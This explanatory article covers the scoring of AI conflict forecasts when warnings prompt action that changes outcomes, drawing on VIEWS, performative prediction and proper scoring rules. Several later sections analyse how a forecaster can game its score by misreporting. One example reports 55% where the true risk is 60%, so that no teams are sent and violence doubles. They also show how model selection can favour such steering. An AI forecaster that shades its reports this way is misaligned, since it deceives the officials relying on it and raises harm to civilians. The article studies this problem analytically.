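# How to evaluate AI conflict forecasts when warnings prompt action that changes the outcome

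## What a conflict warning is and why acting on it distorts its score

A conflict forecast is a stated probability of political violence in a given place and period, or an expected number of deaths from it. It becomes a warning when the forecaster passes it to someone who can act on it. Work on such warnings expanded in the 1970s as aid agencies sought to anticipate refugee flows, and the field gained new funding and expert groups after the genocides in Rwanda and Bosnia in the 1990s. Sweijs and Teer (2022), in *Practices, Principles and Promises of Conflict Early Warning Systems*, trace this history and define an early warning as a timely message about an imminent crisis that enables its recipients to prevent, soften or prepare for it.

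That purpose clashes with the usual way of grading a forecaster, which is to compare its forecasts with what happened. Suppose an AI system warns that fighting is likely in a district, mediators go in, and no fighting comes. The mediators may have prevented it, or the district may have stayed peaceful without them. The list of forecasts and outcomes is the same in both cases, so a system whose warnings people heed can end up with a worse record than one they ignore.

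### Who warns whom, and what the recipients can do

Sweijs and Teer examined eleven early warning systems. The European Union, the African Union, two African regional blocs, and the Dutch and German governments run some of them. Research institutes and non-governmental organisations, such as the International Crisis Group and the Danish Refugee Council, run others. The systems' forecast horizons range from days to four years.

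One of the eleven is VIEWS, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System, a public machine-learning system that the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) runs with Uppsala University. According to PRIO's project page, *VIEWS*, its monthly forecasts extend up to 36 months ahead. They cover whole countries and, in Africa and the Middle East, also squares of 55 by 55 kilometres. For 2026, PRIO (2025) forecast about 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine and 4,300 in Sudan. Håvard Hegre, the project's leader, cautioned at the time that diplomacy, peacebuilding and aid could change the course of a conflict.

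Another system, the Early Warning Project, ranks more than 160 countries each year by their risk of a new mass killing, according to its *About the Statistical Risk Assessment*. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which runs the project, says the model identifies countries that resemble past cases in the year or two before the killing began. Systems differ a good deal in what they forecast and how, but Rød, Gåsste and Hegre (2024), in *A review and comparison of conflict early warning systems*, found that they overlap significantly on which countries face the highest risk.

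Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025) write in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* that users of warnings try to prevent escalation or, "more realistically", to limit its consequences. *From signals to systems*, an article on Anticipation Hub, a platform for humanitarian agencies, gives examples of both. In parts of Ethiopia and South Sudan, where violence between communities comes in cycles, aid workers support local peace efforts. In Myanmar, where they can rarely prevent displacement, they help people move more safely. In Burkina Faso, Niger and Yemen, they prepare for arrivals.

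An intervention (an action that someone takes because of a warning) distorts the warning's score only if it changes the probability of the forecast event. Stocking a reception centre barely changes the probability of fighting, so an evaluator can still compare a forecast of fighting with what happens. Mediation, if it works, makes fighting less likely, so the same comparison can mislead.

How tightly an organisation ties action to the forecast also matters. Wagner and Jaime (2020) describe "forecast-based action", in which a forecast that reaches an agreed threshold releases a fixed sum for agreed measures. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization is working with the VIEWS team on a similar protocol for food crises. The Danish Refugee Council instead uses a double trigger, in which an AI-supported model picks out districts where displacement may rise unusually fast, and communities there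 watch for signs such as closed markets or more armed men on the roads. Sweijs and Teer would keep the link loose in conflict work, so that officials have time to consider whether acting might make things worse.

That is a reasonable position, but it makes the forecasts harder to evaluate. An automatic trigger lets the evaluator know where somebody acted, but when officials use their discretion and keep their decisions secret, often nobody outside the ministry knows. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to a funder, names the British, German and Canadian governments as users of VIEWS and adds that its makers are "rarely made privy to how the forecasts are used". The makers therefore cannot separate the forecasts that changed something from those that did not.

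### Hits, false alarms and the usual scores

Turning a probability into a yes-or-no warning requires someone to choose a threshold. Violence after a warning is a hit, a warning without violence is a false alarm, and violence without a warning is a miss. The hit rate is the share of outbreaks that had a warning, and the false alarm rate is the share of peaceful cases that had a warning. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but cannot reduce it.

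Because violence is rare, these rates are easy to misread. Mueller and Rauh (2016), in *Why we fail to prevent civil wars*, built a model on topics in nearly 700,000 news articles and forecast the outbreak of civil war a year ahead. It reached a hit rate of almost 90% at a false alarm rate of 20%, which sounds excellent. But civil wars begin in only about 2% of country-years. In 1,000 country-years there are thus 20 outbreaks, of which the model catches 18, and 980 cases without an outbreak, of which it flags 196. That makes about 12 warnings for every hit. (Mueller and Rauh's column glosses the two rates as shares of warnings. On that reading nine warnings in ten would come true, when the real figure is about one in twelve.)

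A false alarm isn't necessarily an error either. A forecaster who gives conflict a 60% chance expects peace four times in ten. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) describes a model that kept flagging areas of northeastern Nigeria after the jihadist group Boko Haram retreated in 2015. Those flags counted as false positives, but the paper argues that the long-term risk there had never gone away.

Three further measures don't depend on a fixed threshold. The first, discrimination, is how well the forecasts rank cases by risk. It is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that a case with violence was given a higher risk than a case without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Halving every forecast leaves the AUC unchanged. A forecaster can do well on discrimination but badly on the second measure, calibration, or the reverse. Calibration is how closely the forecast probabilities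 match how often violence occurs, so about 60% of the cases with a forecast of 60% should see violence.

The Brier score combines the two. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for violence and 0 for none, averaged over cases, and lower is better. Stating 50% every time earns 0.25. For a group of cases that all have the same forecast *f*, and of which a share *p* turn violent, the average works out as

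(*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term is the penalty for poor calibration. The second measures how mixed the outcomes were, and no single forecast for the whole group could remove it. The percentage of correct forecasts is much less informative than this breakdown. Hegre and colleagues note that 87% of country-months in their data have no deaths, so a forecaster who always predicted none would be right 87% of the time but miss every month with deaths.

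### One hundred districts and a 55% rule

Suppose a district has a no-action risk of 60%, meaning that the probability of violence is 60% if nobody acts on the warning. This figure already accounts for mediators who would have come anyway. A ministry can lower the risk to 30% by sending a team, but it does so only if the forecast exceeds 55%. The forecaster correctly estimates the no-action risk and forecasts 60%.

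Now take 100 such districts. If the ministry ignored the forecasts, about 60 districts would see an outbreak. The forecaster would look perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of

0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24.

But 60% is above the threshold, so the ministry sends a team to all 100, and about 30 see an outbreak. The same forecasts now earn

0.3 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.048 + 0.252 = 0.30.

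Hits have fallen from 60 to 30 and false alarms have risen from 40 to 70. Anyone who reads the record will conclude that the forecaster is badly overconfident, since it keeps forecasting 60% for something that happens 30% of the time. In the formula above, the spread of outcomes has shrunk from 0.24 to 0.21, so all of the loss comes from the calibration term, which has risen from zero to 0.09. The forecaster scores worse because 30 more districts stayed peaceful, which is what the ministry wanted. There is no easy fix, because with these numbers no forecast the ministry could receive would match the risk that follows it.

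Acting on warnings also lowers the forecaster's measured discrimination. Suppose there are also 100 calmer districts with a no-action risk of 40%, and the forecaster correctly gives each a 40% forecast. The ministry doesn't act in these districts, and 40 see violence. If it had not acted anywhere, the AUC over all 200 districts would have been 0.60. Once it acts on the warnings, the districts with the higher forecasts become the more peaceful ones. The AUC drops to about 0.45, below the 0.50 expected from random guessing, even though the forecaster ranked every district correctly by no-action risk.

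### The outcome nobody sees

Statisticians describe each district as having two potential outcomes: *Y*(1) with the intervention and *Y*(0) without it. Each equals 1 if violence breaks out and 0 if it does not. The effect of the intervention is the difference between the two. The ministry can observe only one of them, because it cannot both send a team to a district and not send one in the same month.

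The no-action risk is the probability that *Y*(0), the outcome without action, is 1. Wherever the ministry acts, the record contains *Y*(1), the outcome with action. Scoring the 60% forecast against that record compares a forecast of *Y*(0) with *Y*(1).

Suppose instead that the forecaster was wrong, the risk without action in the 100 districts was 30% all along, and the ministry's teams had no effect. There would again be 100 forecasts of 60%, 100 interventions, about 30 outbreaks and a Brier score of 0.30. The record would therefore not distinguish this forecaster from the accurate one. More data of the same kind would not help, since 10,000 districts would only give a more precise estimate of the 30% outbreak rate with intervention. Estimating the risk without action requires other evidence, such as outcomes in districts where the ministry did not intervene for reasons unrelated to their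 risk.

Even if an evaluator somehow knew both risks, 60% without action and 30% with it, they would not know which districts the teams saved. If intervention never provokes violence, then out of 100 districts, 30 have outbreaks regardless, 30 stay quiet because of the teams, and 40 would have stayed quiet anyway. But the totals would be the same if the teams prevented 60 outbreaks and provoked 30 others. An evaluator can hope to estimate the net effect, which is 30 fewer outbreaks in both cases, but usually cannot determine whether any single warning was right.

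### Warnings that defeat or fulfil themselves

A performative prediction is one that changes the probability of the thing it predicts. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, credit the term to Perdomo and colleagues and give two hospital examples. A forecast that a patient will soon be readmitted is self-defeating if it prompts follow-up care that keeps the patient well, while a forecast that a patient will die is self-fulfilling if it leads doctors to withdraw treatment and the patient dies as a result.

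The best real example of a self-defeating warning close to conflict forecasting comes from Akobo County in South Sudan, though it concerns displacement rather than violence. In mid-May 2024, a Danish Refugee Council model forecast that 1,500 people would be displaced over the following three months. The forecast triggered a response, and the Council paid for dialogue between the communities to reduce tensions, according to Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory Action for conflict-induced displacement in South Sudan*. *Helping Danish Refugee Council anticipate and prevent forced displacement*, published by ACLED, which supplies the model's conflict data, credits the response with preventing 2,800 displacements.

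That is nearly twice as many as the model had forecast. The two figures need not contradict each other, since the forecast may have been too low. But nobody counted 2,800 people who did not flee. The figure depends on an assumption about how many would have fled otherwise, which evidently differed from the forecast. It also covers only a short period. The Norwegian Refugee Council's *Escalating crisis in Akobo County, Jonglei State* (2026) gives preliminary estimates that more than 200,000 people fled Akobo town and its surroundings in March 2026, after the army ordered an evacuation. This later displacement doesn't show whether the 2024 forecast was right, but it does limit what "prevented" can mean.

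Documented cases of conflict warnings that fulfilled themselves are hard to find, so the example here is hypothetical. Sweijs and Teer quote a researcher who forecast coups, imagining that Nigeria's then president, Muhammadu Buhari, might read the forecasts and avert his own removal, which would make the warning self-defeating. But Sweijs and Teer worry that an authoritarian leader might take such a forecast as a reason to crush dissent and that the victims might retaliate, in which case the warning would have helped cause the violence.

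In the crackdown example, the no-action risk is 30%, the forecaster wrongly forecasts 60%, and the government's response doubles the risk to 60%. Across 100 districts there are about 60 outbreaks, so the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated and earns 0.24, the score that the honest and accurate forecaster would have earned if nobody had acted.

| No-action risk | Response to a forecast of 60% | Outbreaks per 100 | Brier score |
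|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | 60 | 0.24 |
| 60% | Team halves the risk | 30 | 0.30 |
| 30% | Team has no effect | 30 | 0.30 |
| 30% | Crackdown doubles the risk | 60 | 0.24 |

A forecast may score badly because people acted on it, even if the forecaster made no error. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) makes this point about prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a public probability. When a market puts an outcome at 85% and the opposite happens, the published price may have prompted the other side to act, though observers are tempted to blame the forecast. The table suggests that good scores deserve equal suspicion.

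### Three questions in place of one score

It helps, then, to stop asking whether a forecaster is "accurate" and to ask three narrower things about it.

A forecast is accurate in the strict sense if its no-action risk, the probability it gives for *Y*(0), is right. To check this, an evaluator needs cases in which nobody acted on the forecast, or a credible estimate of what would have happened without action in the cases where somebody did. In the running example, the no-action risk is right despite the score of 0.30.

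The operator, the body that runs the forecaster and wants less violence, cares whether the warnings lead to better decisions. Testing this means comparing what happens when decision-makers have the warnings with what happens when they don't, including the cost of intervening. The forecaster's accuracy about risk does not determine the answer. If it put each of the 100 districts at 80%, it would be 20 points out, but the ministry would send the same teams. Even perfectly accurate risk estimates do harm if the reader responds with a crackdown, and they have no effect if the reader had already decided what to do.

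The ministry's rule gives the forecaster an incentive to steer, which means choosing a forecast for its effect on events, and so on the forecaster's score, instead of for its truth. A forecaster trying only to get the best Brier score would do better to report 55%, which would keep the teams at home and let 60 districts see violence instead of 30. This calculation shows the incentive, but whether a particular system would act on it has to be tested.

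## When a forecast that changes events can still be correct

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that theory and statistics alone could not forecast the economy. People would act on a forecast published with enough authority, he reasoned, and their actions would change the outcome. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023), he thought the problem affected social forecasts in general, but not forecasts of natural events. One of his examples was Sherlock Holmes fleeing from Moriarty by train. If Moriarty expects Holmes to ride to Dover, he will wait there, so Holmes should get off early. But Moriarty can work that out too, and so on without end.

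The case of the ministry and its 100 districts seems to support Morgenstern. The ministry sends a team when the forecast is above the 55% threshold, so a forecast of 60% leads to a risk of 30%. If the forecast is 30%, it sends no team and the risk stays at 60%.

### A curve that has to cross the diagonal

Two replies to this kind of pessimism appeared in 1954, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani about prices and one by Herbert Simon about election forecasts that might sway voters. Grunberg and Modigliani separated private predictions, which cannot affect events, from public ones, which can. For the ministry's districts, the correct private prediction is the no-action risk, 60%. A correct public prediction matches the probability of violence after people have heard it and reacted. Such a forecast is called self-consistent.

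Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present Simon's argument as a drawing exercise on a square sheet of paper. The horizontal axis is the published forecast *f*, from 0 to 100%, and the vertical axis is the probability of violence that follows, *R*(*f*). The two are equal on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The curve of *R*(*f*) starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge, because the forecast there is 0 and the risk cannot be lower. It ends on or below the diagonal at the right edge, because the forecast there is 100% and the risk cannot be higher. A pencil that draws the curve without lifting must therefore touch the diagonal somewhere, and at that point *f* = *R*(*f*).

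The argument works only if the curve is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a jump in the risk. The ministry's rule breaks this condition. Its curve stays at 60% until the forecast reaches 55%, then drops to 30%, and the diagonal passes through the gap without meeting the curve.

Suppose the ministry replaced its rule with a gradual one. It would send nobody at a forecast of 30% or below and a full team at 90% or above. Between those forecasts, the size of the team and the resulting reduction in risk would grow linearly with the forecast. Over that range the curve is *R*(*f*) = 0.75 − 0.5*f*.

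| Published forecast | Risk that follows under the 55% rule | Risk that follows under the gradual rule |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 55% | 60% | 47.5% |
| 60% | 30% | 45% |
| 90% | 30% | 30% |

A forecast of 50% is now self-consistent, because it brings a team at a third of full strength, which lowers the risk from 60% without action to 50%.

If teams come in only one size, the ministry can draw lots instead. At a forecast of 50%, it would send full teams to a randomly chosen third of the districts. Out of 300 districts, the 100 with teams would have about 30 outbreaks and the other 200 about 120, for a total of about 150, which matches the 50% forecast. Because the choice is random, the ministry can also use the districts without teams to estimate the no-action risk.

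A self-consistent forecast does not show what the risk would be without action. Someone who mistook the 50% forecast for the no-action risk would think that a full team lowers the risk by 20 percentage points, when the actual reduction is 30. There may also be more than one self-consistent forecast. In the crackdown example, a forecast of 60% came true because the government's response doubled the risk. A forecast of 30% would also have come true if it had provoked no crackdown, and there would have been 30 fewer outbreaks per 100 districts.

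Finding a self-consistent forecast is harder than proving that one exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must know the whole response curve, including how far people will believe the forecast. If the ministry half-trusted its forecaster and made half the usual effort whatever the forecast, the self-consistent forecast would be 54% instead of 50%. A forecaster who misjudged the ministry's trust would get this number wrong, even with a perfect understanding of the conflict.

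The economists did not settle how widely the 1954 result applies. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that most self-defeating public predictions have at least one correct version. Jordan's result concerns markets and does not apply directly to a ministry, but it suggests caution about assuming that real responses are as well behaved as the pencil curve.

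### Retraining, stability and optimality

Standard machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed source which the model cannot affect. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) dropped that assumption in the paper that founded the field of performative prediction. They introduced a distribution map, *D*(*θ*), which gives the data that appear once a model with settings *θ* is in use. The performative risk of a model is its average loss ℓ on the data that it brings about itself:

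PR(*θ*) = E[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*).

"Risk" here means expected loss, not the risk of violence. In the district example, the model is a single number *f*, the loss is the Brier score, and the curve *R*(*f*) serves as the distribution map. The performative risk is then the average Brier score when a share *R*(*f*) of districts turns violent.

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a model can be best. A performatively stable model is the best one for the data it produced, so refitting it to those data would change nothing. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which judges each model on the data it would itself produce. For a single probability scored by the Brier score, stable means the same as self-consistent, because the best forecast for a group of districts is the share that see violence, such as 50% when half do.

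An evaluator can check a model's stability by refitting it on the recorded data and seeing whether it changes. Optimality is harder to check, since data gathered under one model generally don't show what would have happened under another. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges what they already believe.

Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining the model. Under the 55% rule, retraining never settles on one forecast. When the model forecasts 60%, the ministry sends teams and violence breaks out in 30% of districts, so the developers retrain the model to forecast 30%. The ministry then sends no teams, violence breaks out in 60% of districts, and the forecast returns to 60% after retraining. Under the gradual rule, the successive forecasts are 60%, 45%, 52.5% and 48.75%, approaching 50%.

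Perdomo and colleagues prove that, in general, retraining converges to a unique stable model if *ε* < *γ*/*β*, where *ε* measures how strongly the data react to the model, *γ* how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and *β* how strongly the slope of the loss depends on the data. For a single number and the Brier score, *γ* and *β* are both 2, so the condition requires the response curve's slope to be less than 1 in absolute value. The gradual rule has a slope of 0.5, so the error halves each round. If the team instead grew from nothing at a forecast of 40% to full strength at 70%, the slope would be 1. A forecast of 50% would still be self-consistent, but retraining from 60% would alternate between 60% and 40% forever.

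The framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. That is doubtful for conflict warnings, because a ministry that has sent teams to several quiet districts may trust the next forecast less. A strong response to warnings can also make learning harder. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove that there is a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. In their worst case, predictions are self-fulfilling in the sample the model learns from but self-defeating in the wider population. A warning system could therefore look well calibrated in its pilot districts and fail in the rest of the country.

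*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other. Under the 55% rule, no forecast is stable, but a forecast of 55% is optimal. It keeps the teams at home and has a performative risk of 0.2425.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the gain from switching models into learning, which means fitting current conditions better, and steering. If a forecaster switches from forecasting 60% to forecasting 55%, and the Brier score falls from 0.30 to 0.2425, the total gain is 0.0575. On the old data, with teams everywhere and outbreaks in 30% of districts, a 55% forecast would have scored 0.2725, so learning accounts for 0.0275 of the gain. The other 0.03 comes from steering, because 30 more districts in every 100 turn violent after the switch.

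Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the same gap with a coin whose bias shifts towards whatever the forecaster announces. In one version, the coin lands heads 60% of the time if the forecaster announces 50%, and each extra point in the forecast adds a fifth of a point to the chance of heads. The stable forecast is 62.5%, and the coin then lands heads 62.5% of the time. The optimal forecast is about 66.7%, although the coin then lands heads only 63.3% of the time. Exaggerating slightly is optimal because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which more than makes up for the loss of calibration.

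Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warn that stable models can be far from optimal and develop algorithms to minimise performative risk directly. That could be dangerous if a conflict forecaster is graded on accuracy. Suppose the crackdown that follows an alarm raises the risk from 30% to 90%. A forecast of 30% would have an expected Brier score of 0.21, while an alarm of 90% would have a better score of 0.09. Both forecasts are stable because each matches the risk that results from it, but the optimal one leads to 60 more outbreaks per 100 districts. However, the framework doesn't require the loss to measure accuracy, so an operator could minimise the violence itself.

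### Calibration by lottery

Until recently, methods for finding stable models relied on some form of continuity, which excluded thresholds like the ministry's. Perdomo (2025) removed that restriction in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proving that a forecaster who may randomise can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, however abruptly people respond. In his example of an abrupt response, school counsellors give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a cutoff.

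The method starts from existing algorithms that stay calibrated over a long series of forecasts even when an adversary picks the outcomes. The forecaster runs such an algorithm for *n* rounds, publishing a forecast each time and observing what follows. For each new case, the forecaster then uses one of the *n* forecasting rules from those rounds, chosen at random. The calibration error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, as it would if forecasts had no effect on events. For a single test of overall calibration, the bound guarantees an error below five points with 95% confidence after about 25,000 forecasts. This is a worst-case figure, and a forecaster might need far fewer in practice.

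Under the 55% rule, the randomised forecaster would say 55% in five districts out of six and slightly more than 55% in the sixth. Out of 600 districts, the 500 without a team would have about 300 outbreaks and the 100 with a team about 30, for a total of about 330, or 55%. An evaluator who groups all forecasts between 50% and 60% will therefore find perfect calibration, while one who splits them exactly at 55% will find outbreak rates of 60% on one side and 30% on the other. Perdomo's concrete algorithms guarantee calibration only against tests that vary smoothly with the forecast, which excludes a split at the threshold.

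The lottery achieves calibration but also leads to about 150 more outbreaks than if the forecaster had reported the no-action risk of 60%. With that forecast, the ministry would have sent teams to all 600 districts, and about 180 outbreaks would have occurred.

Perdomo himself shows that calibrated forecasts can be nearly worthless. He imagines an event whose probability is always one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no fixed forecast matches the probability it produces. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50% and slightly more is calibrated, but the forecasts barely vary and explain none of the variation in outcomes. Their average squared error is 0.25, about the worst possible in this example. Forecasting either 0% or 100% would score 0.01, because the outcome would match the forecast almost every time. If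 the event were an outbreak of violence, the forecaster would get that same score whether the forecast made peace or war nearly certain.

The theorem allows forecasts to change outcomes, but not the information used in later forecasts. This limit matters particularly for conflict forecasting because conflict models usually take recent violence as an input. A team that prevents violence in a district this month therefore also changes the data used for next month's forecast.

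### One forecast for each action

All of these results concern a forecaster who must give one number. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) lets the forecaster give a conditional forecast, which is a set of forecasts, one for each action the recipient might take. The UN's climate panel works this way when it projects temperatures for different air pollution scenarios, and some famine and epidemic forecasters also state the action they assume. For the ministry, the conditional forecast would be "60% without a team, 30% with one".

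Boeken and colleagues first define correctness for a single forecast *F* of an outcome *Y*. It is correct if

*F* = *P*(*Y* | do(*F*)),

where do(*F*) means that someone issues the forecast and the world reacts. This is self-consistency again. For a conditional forecast, the same equation must hold separately for each action *A*:

*F*(*Y* | *A* = *a*) = *P*(*Y* | *A* = *a*, do(*F*)).

A forecast is called observationally correct if the equation holds for every action that might follow it, counterfactually correct if the equation holds for the actions that never follow it, and fully correct if both are true.

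Suppose the ministry now applies its 55% rule to the first of the two numbers. That number is 60%, so the ministry sends a team, and violence occurs in about 30 of every 100 such districts, which matches the second number. No single-number forecast could be correct under this threshold, but the two-number forecast can be, because the ministry's decision determines which number applies without making either one false.

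This works because the risk with a team is 30% whatever the forecaster says, and the risk without one is 60%. Boeken and colleagues call this forecast-invariance: once the action is known, the probability of violence no longer depends on the forecast. Their Theorem 1 starts from a causal diagram, a chart of arrows showing which things can affect which. It proves that the following statements are equivalent for any such diagram:

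- every world that fits the diagram has an observationally correct forecast;
- every such world has a fully correct forecast;
- every such world is forecast-invariant;
- in the diagram, the action blocks every connection between the forecast and the outcome.

The proof has two parts. If the recorded action blocks every path from the forecast to violence, the probability of violence given each action does not depend on the forecast, so the forecaster only has to state that probability. If some path bypasses the recorded action, Boeken and colleagues construct a world where that path always makes the forecast false. In other worlds with such a path, a correct forecast may still exist, for instance if people respond gradually, but the diagram alone does not guarantee one.

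If the ministry always sends a team, the record can be used to test only the half of a conditional forecast that assumes a team is sent. A forecaster who said "90% without a team, 30% with one" would have the same record as one who gave a different first number and the same second. Boeken and colleagues also prove that ordinary scoring rules may reward misstating the numbers, even when a correct conditional forecast exists.

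### Who else reads the warning

For a conflict warning, forecast-invariance requires that the forecast affect violence only through the action that the evaluator records. This condition fails if a 90% forecast leads the ministry to send twenty mediators and a 60% forecast leads it to send five, but the evaluator records only that a team was sent. The forecast then also affects violence through the size of the team, which the evaluator would need to record too.

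Forecast-invariance can also fail, less obviously, when the ministry has information the forecaster lacks, such as embassy reports. If the ministry sends a team despite a forecast of 20%, the reports were probably alarming, so the district is likely to be more dangerous than others with teams. Violence among districts with teams then varies with the forecast, even if the forecast has no effect of its own. Forecast-invariance therefore also requires that no unrecorded factor influences both the action and the violence. The evaluator could record the ministry's own assessment or have the ministry assign some teams at random.

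Anyone, including a militia, can read public forecasts such as those from VIEWS. Suppose that in a district with a team, the risk is 30% if a militia stays away and 45% if it comes. Hoping for surprise, the militia comes only where the published risk with a team is below 40%. If the forecaster publishes a number below 40%, the militia comes and the risk is 45%. If the forecaster publishes 40% or more, the militia stays away and the risk is 30%. No published forecast for the district with a team can then be correct, which is the problem the conditional forecast was supposed to remove.

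Civilians who act on a warning can also cause the violence it predicted. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) describes "reactive conflict", in which one side believes that the other is aggressive, attacks first, and provokes the violence it expected. For example, police attack an unruly crowd that would have dispersed if they had held off, and the crowd fights back. Those involved often don't notice that their own belief started the sequence, so they conclude that the belief was correct. Villagers who arm themselves after reading a warning, and provoke violence by doing so, might likewise conclude that the forecaster was right.

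Markets can react in a similar way. In a bank run, another of Biggs's examples, each withdrawal persuades more depositors that the bank is failing. A published warning might likewise lead traders to leave a town or hoard grain, and the resulting shortages might add to the tension. Palacio-Vera's model suggests that such reactions are most dangerous when nearly everyone does what they expect others to do, as in a bank run. A public forecast that people fully believe can then come true even if the private forecast behind it was wrong. Forecasts are much less able to bring about what they predict when many people do the opposite of what they expect from others, like drivers who avoid a road they think will be busy.

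These mechanisms are plausible, but there is little direct evidence that armed groups, villagers or traders respond to published conflict forecasts. Boeken and colleagues concede that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice. Their framework allows the "action" to consist of several recorded variables, so a forecaster could add evacuations, troop movements and grain prices. But with five yes-or-no variables, the forecaster would have to give 32 forecasts for each district. Conditioning on whether the militia attacks would not help much either, since that is largely what the ministry wants to know.

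Another option is to forecast only over periods too short for anyone to react. Boeken and colleagues mention that some Covid-19 forecasters did this to keep unknown future policies from affecting their targets. This approach would make conflict forecasts easier to score, but the warnings would come too late for anyone to act on them.

Sending warnings confidentially closes more of the side channels, but then civilians cannot use the forecasts and outsiders cannot check them. Secrecy also isn't always possible. Under the Danish Refugee Council's double trigger, the communities at risk help decide whether to act, so they have to be told something.

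Ignoring how readers other than the ministry react to a forecast causes only a small error if their reactions barely change the risk. Suppose a forecaster ignores those readers but knows the risk for each action the ministry could take. If publication shifts the risk by at most three percentage points once the ministry's action is fixed, the forecast will be off by at most three points. Nobody appears to have measured that shift for a public conflict forecast.

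## What scoring rules reward when forecasts change events

Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster needs an incentive to give it, which scoring rules are meant to provide. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets its best expected score by stating its true belief, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. The Brier score, where lower is better, is strictly proper as long as the forecast cannot affect the event. If the forecaster believes the event has probability *p* and forecasts *f*, its expected score is (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster controls only the first term, so it does best to forecast *p*.

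When the forecast changes *p*, the forecaster also affects the second term, which is largest when violence has a 50% chance of occurring and zero when it is certain or impossible. The forecaster can therefore improve their score by making the outcome easier to predict, as with the coin whose bias follows the forecast.

### Why 55% beats 60%

In the ministry's 100 districts, the true risk of violence without action is 60%. If a forecaster reports 55% instead, its expected Brier score improves from 0.30 to 0.2425, but the share of districts with violence doubles from 30% to 60%.

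If a forecast *f* leads to a risk *r*, the expected score simplifies to *f*² + *r*(1 − 2*f*). For a forecast of 60%, that is 0.36 − 0.2*r*, so the score gets worse as the teams reduce the risk. It is 0.24 if they have no effect, 0.30 if they halve the risk and 0.36 if they prevent all violence. Any forecaster that has issued a warning above 50% likewise expects a better score when violence is more likely.

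Whether the Brier score rewards a forecast that allows violence depends on the ministry's threshold for action. Suppose the ministry acted on any forecast above 40%. A forecast of exactly 40% would keep the teams at home and score 0.28, while a forecast slightly above 40% would send them and score about 0.22. A forecaster minimising the score would now bring in the teams, while still understating the no-action risk by almost 20 points. With these risks, the score favours sending the teams if the threshold is below 50% and keeping them at home if it is above. But the ministry presumably sets its threshold by weighing the cost of a team against the violence it prevents, and the resulting threshold may not be below 50%.

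This can happen even if the forecaster doesn't intend to influence events. An operator might run several models for a year and keep the one with the best record, which would favour a model that forecasts 55% even if nobody had thought about its effect on the ministry. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists this kind of selection among the routes to steering, along with models that search over possible forecasts and compare their expected scores.

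### How large the errors can be

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study a forecaster who knows exactly how the world will respond to each forecast. They count a forecast as honest if it is self-consistent, meaning that it matches the event's probability once the world has responded to it. For every strictly proper scoring rule, they find cases where the response is smooth and mild and only one forecast is self-consistent, yet another forecast scores better. If the response is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, the best-scoring forecast has zero probability of being self-consistent, leaving aside forecasts of 0 or 100%.

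For the Brier score and two outcomes, their bound on the error is simple. The gap between the forecast and the risk that follows is at most the slope of the response curve times the forecast's distance from 50%. Setting the derivative of the expected score to zero shows that the gap equals this product whenever the best forecast lies strictly between 0 and 100%:

*f* − *R*(*f*) = *R*′(*f*) × (*f* − 0.5).

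Under the gradual rule, the forecaster has no reason to misreport, but only because the self-consistent forecast happens to be exactly 50%. Suppose that in some more dangerous districts the no-action risk is 80% and a full team lowers it to 50%. The ministry increases the team's size evenly, from no team at a forecast of 20% to a full team at 80%. The self-consistent forecast is now 60%, but the best-scoring forecast is 57.5%, which leads to slightly smaller teams and a risk of 61.25%.

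Scoring rules can reward much larger errors when forecasts are self-fulfilling. Suppose warnings spread panic, so that each extra point in the forecast adds half a point to the risk, and a forecast of 51% would produce a risk of 51%. Reporting 51% scores 0.2499. Reporting 100% scores better, at 0.245, because it raises the risk to 75.5%. The forecast is then 24.5 points too high, close to the bound of 25 points at this slope, and violence is nearly 50% more likely than if the forecaster had reported 51%.

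Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, using 948 randomly generated linear responses. They measured the error as the square root of the summed squared gaps between forecast and actual probabilities. The mean error was 0.10 and the median was 0.076. These results suggest that the problem isn't confined to contrived cases, but they are of little use for estimating the size of the error for a real ministry, because the responses were random and not based on anyone's behaviour.

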